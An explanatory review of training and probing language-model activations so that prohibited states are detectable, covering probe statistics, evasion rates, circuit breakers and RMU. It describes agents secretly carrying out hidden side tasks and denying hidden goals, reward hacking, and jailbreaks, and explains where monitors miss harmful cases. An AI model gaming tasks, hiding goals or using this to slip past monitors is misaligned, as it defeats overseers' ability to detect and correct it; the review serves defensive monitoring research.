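# Training models so that their own forbidden states become easy to detect

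## What is a forbidden state, and how is one detected?

Developers of large language models prohibit their models from producing certain things, such as working malicious code or instructions for making weapons. Ordinary safety training rewards refusals and penalises compliance, but doesn't directly train the model's internal computations. A smaller family of methods does, by changing the numbers a model computes while it produces prohibited material, so that the material becomes harder to produce or an automated monitor can detect that the model is producing it.

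Interest in such internal signals has grown because text is becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. The usual way to oversee an AI agent is to have a second model review its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the same concern as a reason to develop monitors of a model's internal activity sooner.

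### From tokens to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, so over many layers the vector for "bank" comes to reflect whether earlier words suggest a river or money. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to produce the next token.

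An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token, and it typically holds several thousand numbers. A model with 60 layers that writes a 300-token answer computes 18,000 activations for the answer alone. A *forbidden state* consists of the activations that accompany content or conduct the developer has prohibited. An agent can engage in prohibited conduct without writing anything objectionable, for example by gaming its tests instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect it.

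### What a probe computes

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest and commonest kind, the linear probe, computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight, then add up the products. With a toy activation of three numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5, −1), weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1.2, the products are 3, −0.5 and −0.5, their sum is 2, and the score is 0.8. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score records how far along that direction the activation lies. Everything at right angles to w has no effect on the score, which will matter a good deal later.

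To set the weights, a researcher collects activations from responses labelled harmful or harmless and fits w and b so that the harmful ones score high. A cruder method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as w. The two methods can produce different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fitted probe may settle on a different direction from the one along which activations change with the concept, because fitting optimizes only for accurate detection. If one component of the activation differs between the two groups but also varies widely within each, a fitted probe will give it less weight than the difference of averages does.

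A high probe score does not show that the model is doing something wrong. A model must in some form represent a request for a bomb recipe as harmful in order to refuse it, and Fel and colleagues distinguish this recognition from the expression of harmful content. A probe trained to tell harmful answers from small talk may learn to detect dangerous topics instead, and then flag every polite refusal. What a probe measures therefore depends largely on the choice of harmless examples.

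A detector must also turn hundreds of token scores into one verdict on a response. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tried four ways of doing this on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The first averaged the activations over all tokens before scoring, the second used only the last token, the third averaged the scores within a moving window of 16 tokens and kept the highest average, and the fourth trained a small attention mechanism to weight the tokens. They fitted each probe to 20,000 labelled responses, half safe and half unsafe.

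### From scores to alarms

A *monitor* compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm when the score is higher. It can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The *evasion rate* is the share of harmful responses that raise none, at a stated false positive rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases the evasion rate, so neither rate means much without the other. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false positives but misses every harmful response.

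Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is a useful summary, but it can be slightly misleading, as an idealised example shows.

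A monitor can usually score harmful cases above harmless ones and still miss most harmful cases when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one of the same width with mean 2. If we draw one score from each, the difference between them has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the harmful score is higher with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If only 1% of harmless cases may exceed the threshold, it must be 2.33, which is above the average harmful score. Only Φ(2 − 2.33), or 37%, of harmful cases exceed that threshold, so the evasion rate is 63%.

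If the harmful mean moves out to 4, the same threshold catches 95% of harmful cases. The table repeats the calculation for an intermediate distance and for a much stricter false positive rate of one in ten thousand.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | AUROC | Harmful cases caught at 1% false positives | Harmful cases caught at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 4% |
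| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 61% |

A probe that already ranks cases well may still miss most of the harmful ones at any threshold a company would accept. From the top row to the bottom, AUROC rises by less than 0.08, while the evasion rate at 1% false positives falls from 63% to 5%. That drop is the reason to train a model so that its forbidden states lie further from its harmless ones.

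The false positive rate a company can tolerate depends on volume. At a 1% rate, a million harmless responses produce 10,000 false alarms. If there are also a thousand harmful responses, the monitor with a distance of 2 catches about 370 of them, so about one alarm in 28 is real. Even at a distance of 4, fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Most alarms are real only at the stricter threshold of 0.01%, where the million harmless responses produce 100 false alarms and the monitor with a distance of 4 still catches about 610 of the thousand harmful ones, making about six alarms in seven real.

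Real scores need not follow bell curves, but the measurements by Guan and colleagues come surprisingly close. Their averaging probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, which in the idealised picture corresponds to a distance of about 3. On the test responses, it caught 89.6% of harmful cases with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Two bell curves with the same AUROC would catch about 89% at that rate, but only about three quarters at the 1% rate the researchers had aimed for. They missed that target because they set the threshold on just 51 safe responses. Each response was about 2% of that sample, so a threshold could hit 1% only by luck. On a million harmless responses, a 3.9% rate would produce 39,000 false alarms instead of the planned 10,000.

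The other probes show why probes have to be compared at the same false positive rate. The last-token probe and the moving-window probe had nearly the same AUROC, 0.972 and 0.971. When both thresholds were set to target 1% false positives, the last-token probe caught 74% of harmful responses with 2.5% false positives, and the moving-window probe caught 93% with 6.8%. Those figures alone don't show which is the better monitor. Claims about very low false positive rates require a large harmless sample, because the threshold depends entirely on the few harmless cases that score highest, such as a chemistry lesson, a crime novel, or a refusal that repeats the question.

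### What the training is for

Methods that act on forbidden states have different goals, and a method can succeed at one goal while doing little for another.

Some training tries to make the forbidden state unusable. The best-known example is circuit breakers, which push the activations that accompany harmful text away from their original direction, so that later layers can no longer build a coherent harmful answer from them. Any trace that a monitor could detect is a by-product. The natural test is how often the model still produces harmful text when someone tries to elicit it.

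Other training tries to make the forbidden state *stand out to a monitor*. The model may still be able to write the harmful answer, but not without being noticed. The training can move the means of the two bell curves apart or make each curve narrower. Enlarging all the activations does not help, because the spread grows along with the gap. One variant widens the existing difference between the model's harmful and harmless activations. Another attaches a secret signature, a pattern chosen by the developer that appears with forbidden content and rarely otherwise. The success of this training is measured by the evasion rate at a fixed false positive rate.

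A third approach trains the model to mark the state in its output, usually with a special warning token added to the vocabulary. The monitor then needs no probe, because it can search the output for the token or compare the token's probability with a threshold. This method still has false positive and evasion rates, but they depend on how reliably the model has learned to produce the token, since there is no separate classifier.

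These goals require different evidence. Training that cuts harmful answers from 40% of attempts to 4% makes the model safer, but that result doesn't show whether a monitor would catch the remaining 4%. Those may be the cases where training failed to move the activations, so a probe that depends on that movement would miss them too. Conversely, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful responses protects nobody unless its alerts trigger some action.

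### Original and refitted probes

Any further training changes a model's activations, so it matters which probe is tested afterwards. An *original probe* is one fitted before the training and applied unchanged afterwards, while a *refitted probe* is a new one fitted to the trained model's activations. Suppose harmful and harmless activations at first differ along one axis, and training rotates the difference onto a perpendicular axis. The original probe then does no better than chance, because its score ignores everything perpendicular to w, but a refitted probe uses the new axis and works as well as before.

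The original probe shows whether a monitor already in service would have kept working, while the refitted probe shows whether the activations still contain the information in a form that such a probe can extract. Someone would be in a position to refit the probe only if they had access to the changed model, fresh labelled examples and a reason to suspect that the old probe had stopped working.

Fel and colleagues extend the distinction to five levels, each allowing the monitor to change more than the one before. At the first and strictest level, the researcher reuses the original linear probe. The second allows a refitted linear probe at the same layer. The third allows a refitted nonlinear probe, which can respond to combinations of components that no weighted sum captures. At the fourth, the researcher may move to another layer of the same model, and at the fifth, the researcher may give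 the input or output to a different model. Success at the fifth level is not evidence of what the original model's activations contain.

One of their experiments shows how much the levels can differ. They trained an image model to classify birds without relying on whether the background was land or water. One method they compared, LEACE, edits the activations at a chosen layer so that their average is the same for land and water backgrounds. At that layer, the original linear probe's AUROC for detecting the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. The information was still there despite these low scores. A nonlinear probe at the same layer scored above 0.98, and both linear probes recovered within two more layers.

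A good score from a refitted probe also needs a baseline. If a probe on the trained model reaches an AUROC of 0.98, the gain from training is only the improvement over a probe fitted in the same way to the model before training. On some tasks, that earlier probe may already have scored 0.98.

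## How well can ordinary models be monitored without special training?

A trained signature has to outperform other monitoring methods as well as a probe on the untrained model. A separate classifier can read the answer, and the model's own refusals already separate many harmful requests from harmless ones. On some tasks these alternatives work better than any probe.

### Probes against monitors that read the text

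In their Qwen experiments, Guan and colleagues compared their four probes with two text monitors, and the text monitors did better on complete responses. The researchers collected 918 responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave to two well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and 384 of the responses were harmful. One text monitor was a smaller Qwen model that they fine-tuned on the same labelled responses as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters.

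The text monitors reached AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, against 0.982 for the best probe. With thresholds set to target a 1% false positive rate, the fine-tuned text monitor caught 92.8% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged one of the 483 safe ones. The averaging probe caught slightly fewer harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 19 safe ones.

Probes were more competitive when the monitor had to work while the model was still writing its response. Guan and colleagues rescored each response every 32 characters and recorded where the score first crossed the threshold.

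| Monitor | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught during writing | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, moving window | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
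| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The moving-window probe suits this task because a single suspicious stretch of 16 tokens raises its score, however much harmless text surrounds it. In a 300-token answer, its typical first alarm would come at about the 43rd token. Qwen3Guard was faster, at about the 10th, but it raised more false alarms. The test used only 172 safe responses, of which Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged ten (5.8%) and the probe three (1.7%). An early alarm may not come before the harmful content, since the researchers measured position only as a share of the response's length.

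The clearest advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas a text monitor has to process the whole conversation again. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the moving-window probe. This advantage disappears if the activations come from replaying the text through a second model, which also reduces accuracy. When the researchers replayed the output of a small reasoning model through the 32-billion-parameter model, the best probe's AUROC fell to 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor.

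### Judging the request or predicting the refusal

A monitor can also score the request before the model writes anything. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's activations are a better guide than its behaviour to whether a request is harmful. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply begins, they resembled those for requests that the model accepted.

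The researchers used this to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It computes the model's average activations for harmful and for harmless requests at each layer, then measures which average a new request's activations resemble more. Such a monitor might catch a harmful request even when a jailbreak gets the model to answer it. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that, on the Qwen2 model, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Those test cases were all harmful, so the figures don't show how often either monitor wrongly flags harmless requests.

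Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, supplied the missing comparison. They treat a monitor's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The *judgment* reflects features of the request that make it harmful, while the *plan* reflects how likely the model is to refuse. A score that depends mostly on the plan is a poor check on the model, because any wording that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score.

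Detection rates can't show whether a monitor tracks a model's decision to refuse or only how alarming a request sounds, since well-trained models mostly refuse what is harmful. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models, A and B, on only the requests that one refused and the other answered. They measured how well A's monitor score predicted A's refusals, as an AUROC, and did the same for B. Their statistic is the sum of the two AUROCs minus 1. If both monitors measured only how alarming a request sounds, and this predicted A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it would predict B's with 0.3, because B did the opposite of A on these requests. The statistic would then be zero. A positive value means that each score follows its own model's decisions.

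The team tested 15 open models and 38 kinds of activation classifier, which differed in design, training data and the token position they read. The key test set held 2,248 requests reworded to mislead, including harmful ones with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent words. For Latent Guard, the statistic was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.49. The two positions therefore carry different information, as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

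The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare the monitors with these refusals, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused. Applied at the end of the instruction, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests. It did worse than the refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. Applied just before the reply, it caught 44% and did better than the refusals in 12 models.

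That second result is less of an improvement than it seems. The researchers had counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They audited 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. Much of the gain therefore comes from comparison with a crude way of counting refusals. Across all 38 readers, those that clearly outperformed the refusals also followed the model's own decision, while those independent of it gained at most three percentage points.

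A monitor that flags only as many harmful requests as the model refuses can still be useful, because a second safeguard only has to catch what the first one misses. Applied just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 18% of the harmful requests that counted as answered, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% without access to the model. The study covers only prompts. A probe on the response, like those of Guan and colleagues, can use the harmful content itself.

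### How much the words give away

A probe that detects harmful requests may be detecting little more than vocabulary. The standard check is to train a classifier on word or character counts from the same prompts and compare its performance with the probe's.

In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, a word-count classifier beat Latent Guard in every model. Ordinary linear probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class did better than word counts, with a median AUROC of 0.81 against 0.75. But classifiers using sentence embeddings, in which a small separate model represents a text's meaning as a vector, did about as well as the probes. The probes' one clear advantage over these classifiers was on harmful requests framed persuasively.

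How well ordinary models can be monitored depends heavily on the test set, as Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a study of whether probes still work on a model's successors. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. On kinds of prompt held out from training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters.

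Tsatsos then applied the same probes to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.669, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, but the probe on Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.840. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of everyday instructions.

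These probes evidently respond in part to how harmful a request sounds. A false positive rate measured on everyday instructions would not have shown this. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Lies and hidden tasks

Probes have more potential for detecting deception, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and true from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, demonstrated this with models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two models could give the same denial of the same goal, with one lying and the other telling the truth. A monitor that sees only the denial cannot tell the two apart, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

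Early results with simple probes were strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., ICML 2025) reports a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. But ordinary chat is an easy comparison, like the everyday instructions that Tsatsos's probes almost never flagged.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a harder test. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the transcript. They then tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent does an assigned job and, in some runs, secretly carries out a second task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's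 scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 there, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions without its written reasoning. The difference was much larger at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, one probe design caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. The researchers set every threshold on the test data, which guarantees the 1% rate, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. The probes also kept improving as the training set grew, with no sign of levelling off.

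Asking a model whether it lied can work about as well as using a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the hidden-goal models whether they had answered truthfully and compared their probabilities for admitting and denying a lie. This score reached a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight models, slightly above the probe's 0.908. On the secret tasks, though, the probes did better than self-report.

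A strict threshold can reduce the share of deception a probe catches even more than the idealised bell curves predict. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that deceive under pressure, includes a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. Two equally wide bell curves with that AUROC would give about 71% at 1%. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark counts false positives per turn and catches per run, but it suggests that a few harmless turns score very high. The benchmark's probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed transcripts from Gemini agents, rather than the activations of the agents themselves.

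Different kinds of deception may need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 linear probes and reports that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because it relies on choosing the probes after seeing the results.

### Few examples and doubtful labels

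Developers have the fewest examples of the kind of deception they most want to catch. A well-behaved model might produce thousands of honest transcripts for every verified case of misconduct. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) examines how well a probe works with one to ten positive examples.

They found that probes work better when trained on all the available negatives, instead of only enough to match the number of positives. On a spam-detection task with 1,750 harmless emails, this raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points on average. On a test of honesty with 340 negatives, the gain was 3.4 points. Doubling the number of spam examples with a language model's imitations helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using imitations to increase the number ten- or twentyfold made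 the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style.

The title is more optimistic than the evidence justifies. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers caution that detecting it doesn't guarantee detecting new and complex forms of misconduct. The extra negatives also slightly reduced the share of spam the probes caught when they were switched from emails to text messages.

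*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is telling which examples are deceptive. More examples would not help if nobody could do this. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Researchers usually obtain examples by placing a model in an invented scenario, but the model may be playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone.

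In one widely used scenario, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included, the model plays a stock-trading bot that can hide an illegal trade from its manager. Smith and colleagues question whether a model that lies there is deceiving anyone or following an instruction to play a role. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent lying to the US president and added descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. That test comes from MASK, the benchmark that Tyagi and Heimersheim used to measure honesty and Hollinsworth and colleagues used for part of their training set.

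A prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They conclude that its claim to be Qwen is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by looking for statements the model has reason to believe are false, whatever its intentions. This makes the labels clearer, particularly when the truth appears earlier in the transcript. It doesn't solve the problem of role-play, and it excludes deception that uses true but misleading statements.

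### Which gaps could training close?

Special training can help most where the activations contain the right information but the scores for harmless and harmful cases overlap. The *AgentDecept* probe ranks cases well but misses many harmful ones at a strict threshold. Moving the two groups of scores further apart could let it catch many of these, and would make the exact threshold less important.

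Training might also produce a signal that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the readers that outperformed refusals did so by tracking the model's own decision, and they missed the same cases it did. A developer could train the model to produce a signal whenever it writes forbidden content, even when a jailbreak has made it fully willing to answer. Only tests on new framings can show whether the signal appears however a request is framed.

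Training a signature into a model cannot correct mistakes in the training labels. If the harmful examples merely sound more alarming than the harmless ones, the model will probably learn to produce the signature in response to alarming language, including on the same benign prompts that Tsatsos's probes flagged. Including harmless examples that sound dangerous in the training data fixes this problem for both probes and trained signatures. Similarly, a signature trained on role-played lies may mark only role-play, and further tests on role-play would not reveal the mistake.

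When harm is obvious from the text, labels are fairly reliable, but text monitors already reach an AUROC of 0.996, so the main advantage of a trained signature would be that it takes little compute. There is much more room to improve the detection of deception, but developers have the fewest trustworthy examples of it to train on.

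## How do circuit breakers work, and what trace do they leave?

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) to address a weakness of refusal training. A model that has learned to refuse is still able to write the harmful answer, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal. They reasoned that the activations needed to write a harmful answer don't depend on which attack elicited it, so training that disrupts those activations should also work against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

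Their main method, representation rerouting, redirects the activations that accompany harmful text and keeps all others as close as possible to where they were.

### What the model trains on

Rerouting needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains text that the model should become unable to produce. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests, with harmful answers, in a wide range of categories. They removed any example that closely resembled a question in their test set. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as it did before. Theirs combined ordinary conversations with XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words.

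A model that already refuses well, such as Llama 3, needs more carefully prepared training data. When it is given a harmful request, its activations may reflect an approaching refusal, and training would then disrupt the refusal along with the harmful answer. The researchers therefore added examples that keep the harmful answer but remove the request. These put the model in the middle of harmful text with nothing to refuse, roughly as it would be after a successful jailbreak. The researchers also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve them.

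Across six attacks on Llama 3, adding the answer-only examples lowered the average success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also made the model less capable.

Training on answers alone may also help detection, because the breaker should then respond to the harmful text itself. The best request monitors that Mishra and colleagues studied responded instead to signs that the model was about to refuse.

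### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Rerouting uses one loss for each set of examples, and both compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. The two models read the same text, and for each token they produce an old activation, h_old, and a new one, h_new. On the circuit breaker set, the loss is

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

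The cosine is the dot product of the two activations divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

Suppose the original activation for a harmful token is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table shows the loss for several possible new activations.

| New activation | Length | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
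|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at the top row, where the old and new activations are identical, and the loss reaches zero once they are at right angles. A later layer that reads the activation along its old direction got a value of 5 from (3, 4), but gets 0 from (4, −3). Because of the ReLU, turning the activation further, even until it points backwards, doesn't lower the loss. An exactly reversed activation would still carry the old information with its sign changed. The last row shows that the loss doesn't depend on the activation's length, which matters for the trace.

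On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

retain loss = ‖h_new − h_old‖

If a harmless activation moves from (1, 2) to (1.3, 1.6), the change is (0.3, −0.4) and the loss is the length of that change, 0.5. Distance is stricter than the cosine because it penalises changes in length as well as direction.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss, and the weights change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting weight is α(1 − t/2T) and the retain weight is αt/2T, where α is a constant. For Llama 3, the researchers set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps, so the rerouting weight fell from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from 0 to 5. Halfway through, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5. With a harmful activation at (4, 3) and the harmless one at (1.3, 1.6), the total loss would then be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45, mostly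 from the harmful activation. The schedule lets training disrupt the harmful activations first and repair damage to the harmless ones later.

The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 in both Llama 3 and Mistral. They trained with LoRA, which adds small weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, because it was more stable and preserved more of the model's abilities. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

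### From a random target to a right angle

Rerouting grew out of an earlier method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method together with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They called it RMU, and on hazardous text it uses the loss

forget loss = ‖h_new − c·u‖²

where u is a random vector of length 1, chosen once before training, and c is a constant that sets how long the target is. A second term keeps activations on other text close to the original, much as in rerouting. If u happens to be (1, 0) and c is 6.5, every hazardous activation has the same target, (6.5, 0). An activation of (3, 4) would then have a loss of 3.5² + 4² = 28.25.

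Li and colleagues had first used a more meaningful target. They took the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at [hazardous subject]" and "You are an expert at [hazardous subject]", and pushed activations on hazardous text in that direction. Further experiments showed that random directions did just as well, because the method worked by making the activations longer. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only one point, to 57.1%.

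RMU leaves a conspicuous trace. In Yi-34B, the lengths of activations for hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps. For harmless text from the same fields, they stayed close to those of the original model, even though RMU had not trained on that text. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 research note, describes a similar pattern in Zephyr. At the last token of a hazardous prompt, before the model has written anything, the activations change direction dramatically at layer 8 and their length jumps. The note attributes much of the apparent forgetting to this change, which it compares to flooding the model with "junk" that makes its answers incoherent. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that steering activations this way lowers the model's confidence in the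 tokens it generates.

Zou and colleagues had practical reasons for preferring the cosine loss. RMU's constant c needs a lot of tuning. Li and colleagues had used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for two larger models. On Llama 3, training with the RMU loss failed to converge. On Mistral it worked and was the stronger defence, reducing average attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss. But the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss. The cosine loss therefore offered a better compromise between safety and ability.

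The researchers also tried drawing a new random target at every training step. This worked when all the target's components were positive but failed when they were centred on zero, probably because positive vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Two vectors with thousands of components drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If the components are centred on zero, the similarity is near 0, so successive steps push the activations in unrelated directions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar failure in a relative of RMU. With a fixed random vector, Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, but with a new vector at each step it barely fell.

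The choice of loss affects monitoring, although monitoring was not a reason for the choice. RMU pushes every hazardous activation towards a vector that the developer knows, so the developer could use that vector as the direction of a linear probe. Rerouting only pushes each activation away from its own old direction. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 components, which leaves 4,095 dimensions at right angles to the old direction. No part of the loss rewards harmful activations for being close together or easy to tell from harmless ones, so if a monitor can recognise them, that is a by-product of training meant to disrupt the output.

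### How much harmful output rerouting prevented

Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on two small models that were current in 2024. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test. The averages below cover nine kinds of attack and one condition with no attack.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
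|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Success with no attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Success of the most effective attack | 95.0% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

None of these attacks appeared in training, which supports the idea that disrupting the forbidden state works whatever the attack. A version of Mistral trained to resist one of the attacks did well against that one, but its average across all of them was 31.7%, and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) still used circuit breakers as a baseline. In its tests, they blocked 97.4% of jailbreak attempts on Llama 3 and 90.6% on Mistral.

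Gray Swan AI also combined rerouting with other ways of controlling activations in Cygnet, a model based on Llama-3-8B. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored higher than the original model on MT-Bench and on the average of the knowledge and reasoning tests. Gray Swan AI's *Systems online* presents Cygnet as an example of a model tuned for maximal safety. Because Cygnet combines several methods, its results don't show how much rerouting contributed.

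To test AI agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, that the model could carry out by calling software functions. The original Llama 3 complied with 58% of them, and with 82% when the researchers forced its reply to begin with a function's name. After rerouting, with examples of harmful function calls in the training set, those rates fell to 8% and 14%. A prompt telling the original model to behave safely had little effect when replies were forced, and the model still complied with 78% of the requests. The rerouted model scored slightly higher than the original on ordinary function calling, 76.0 compared with 74.8.

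The protection was stronger against some kinds of harm than others. Zou and colleagues divided the training data into six categories and trained a separate Llama 3 on each. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its resistance in other categories depended largely on how close they were to the one it was trained on. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The choice of training category mattered less for Mistral. A monitor that depends on the breaker would presumably miss the same kinds of harm, since it can't detect a change that training never produced.

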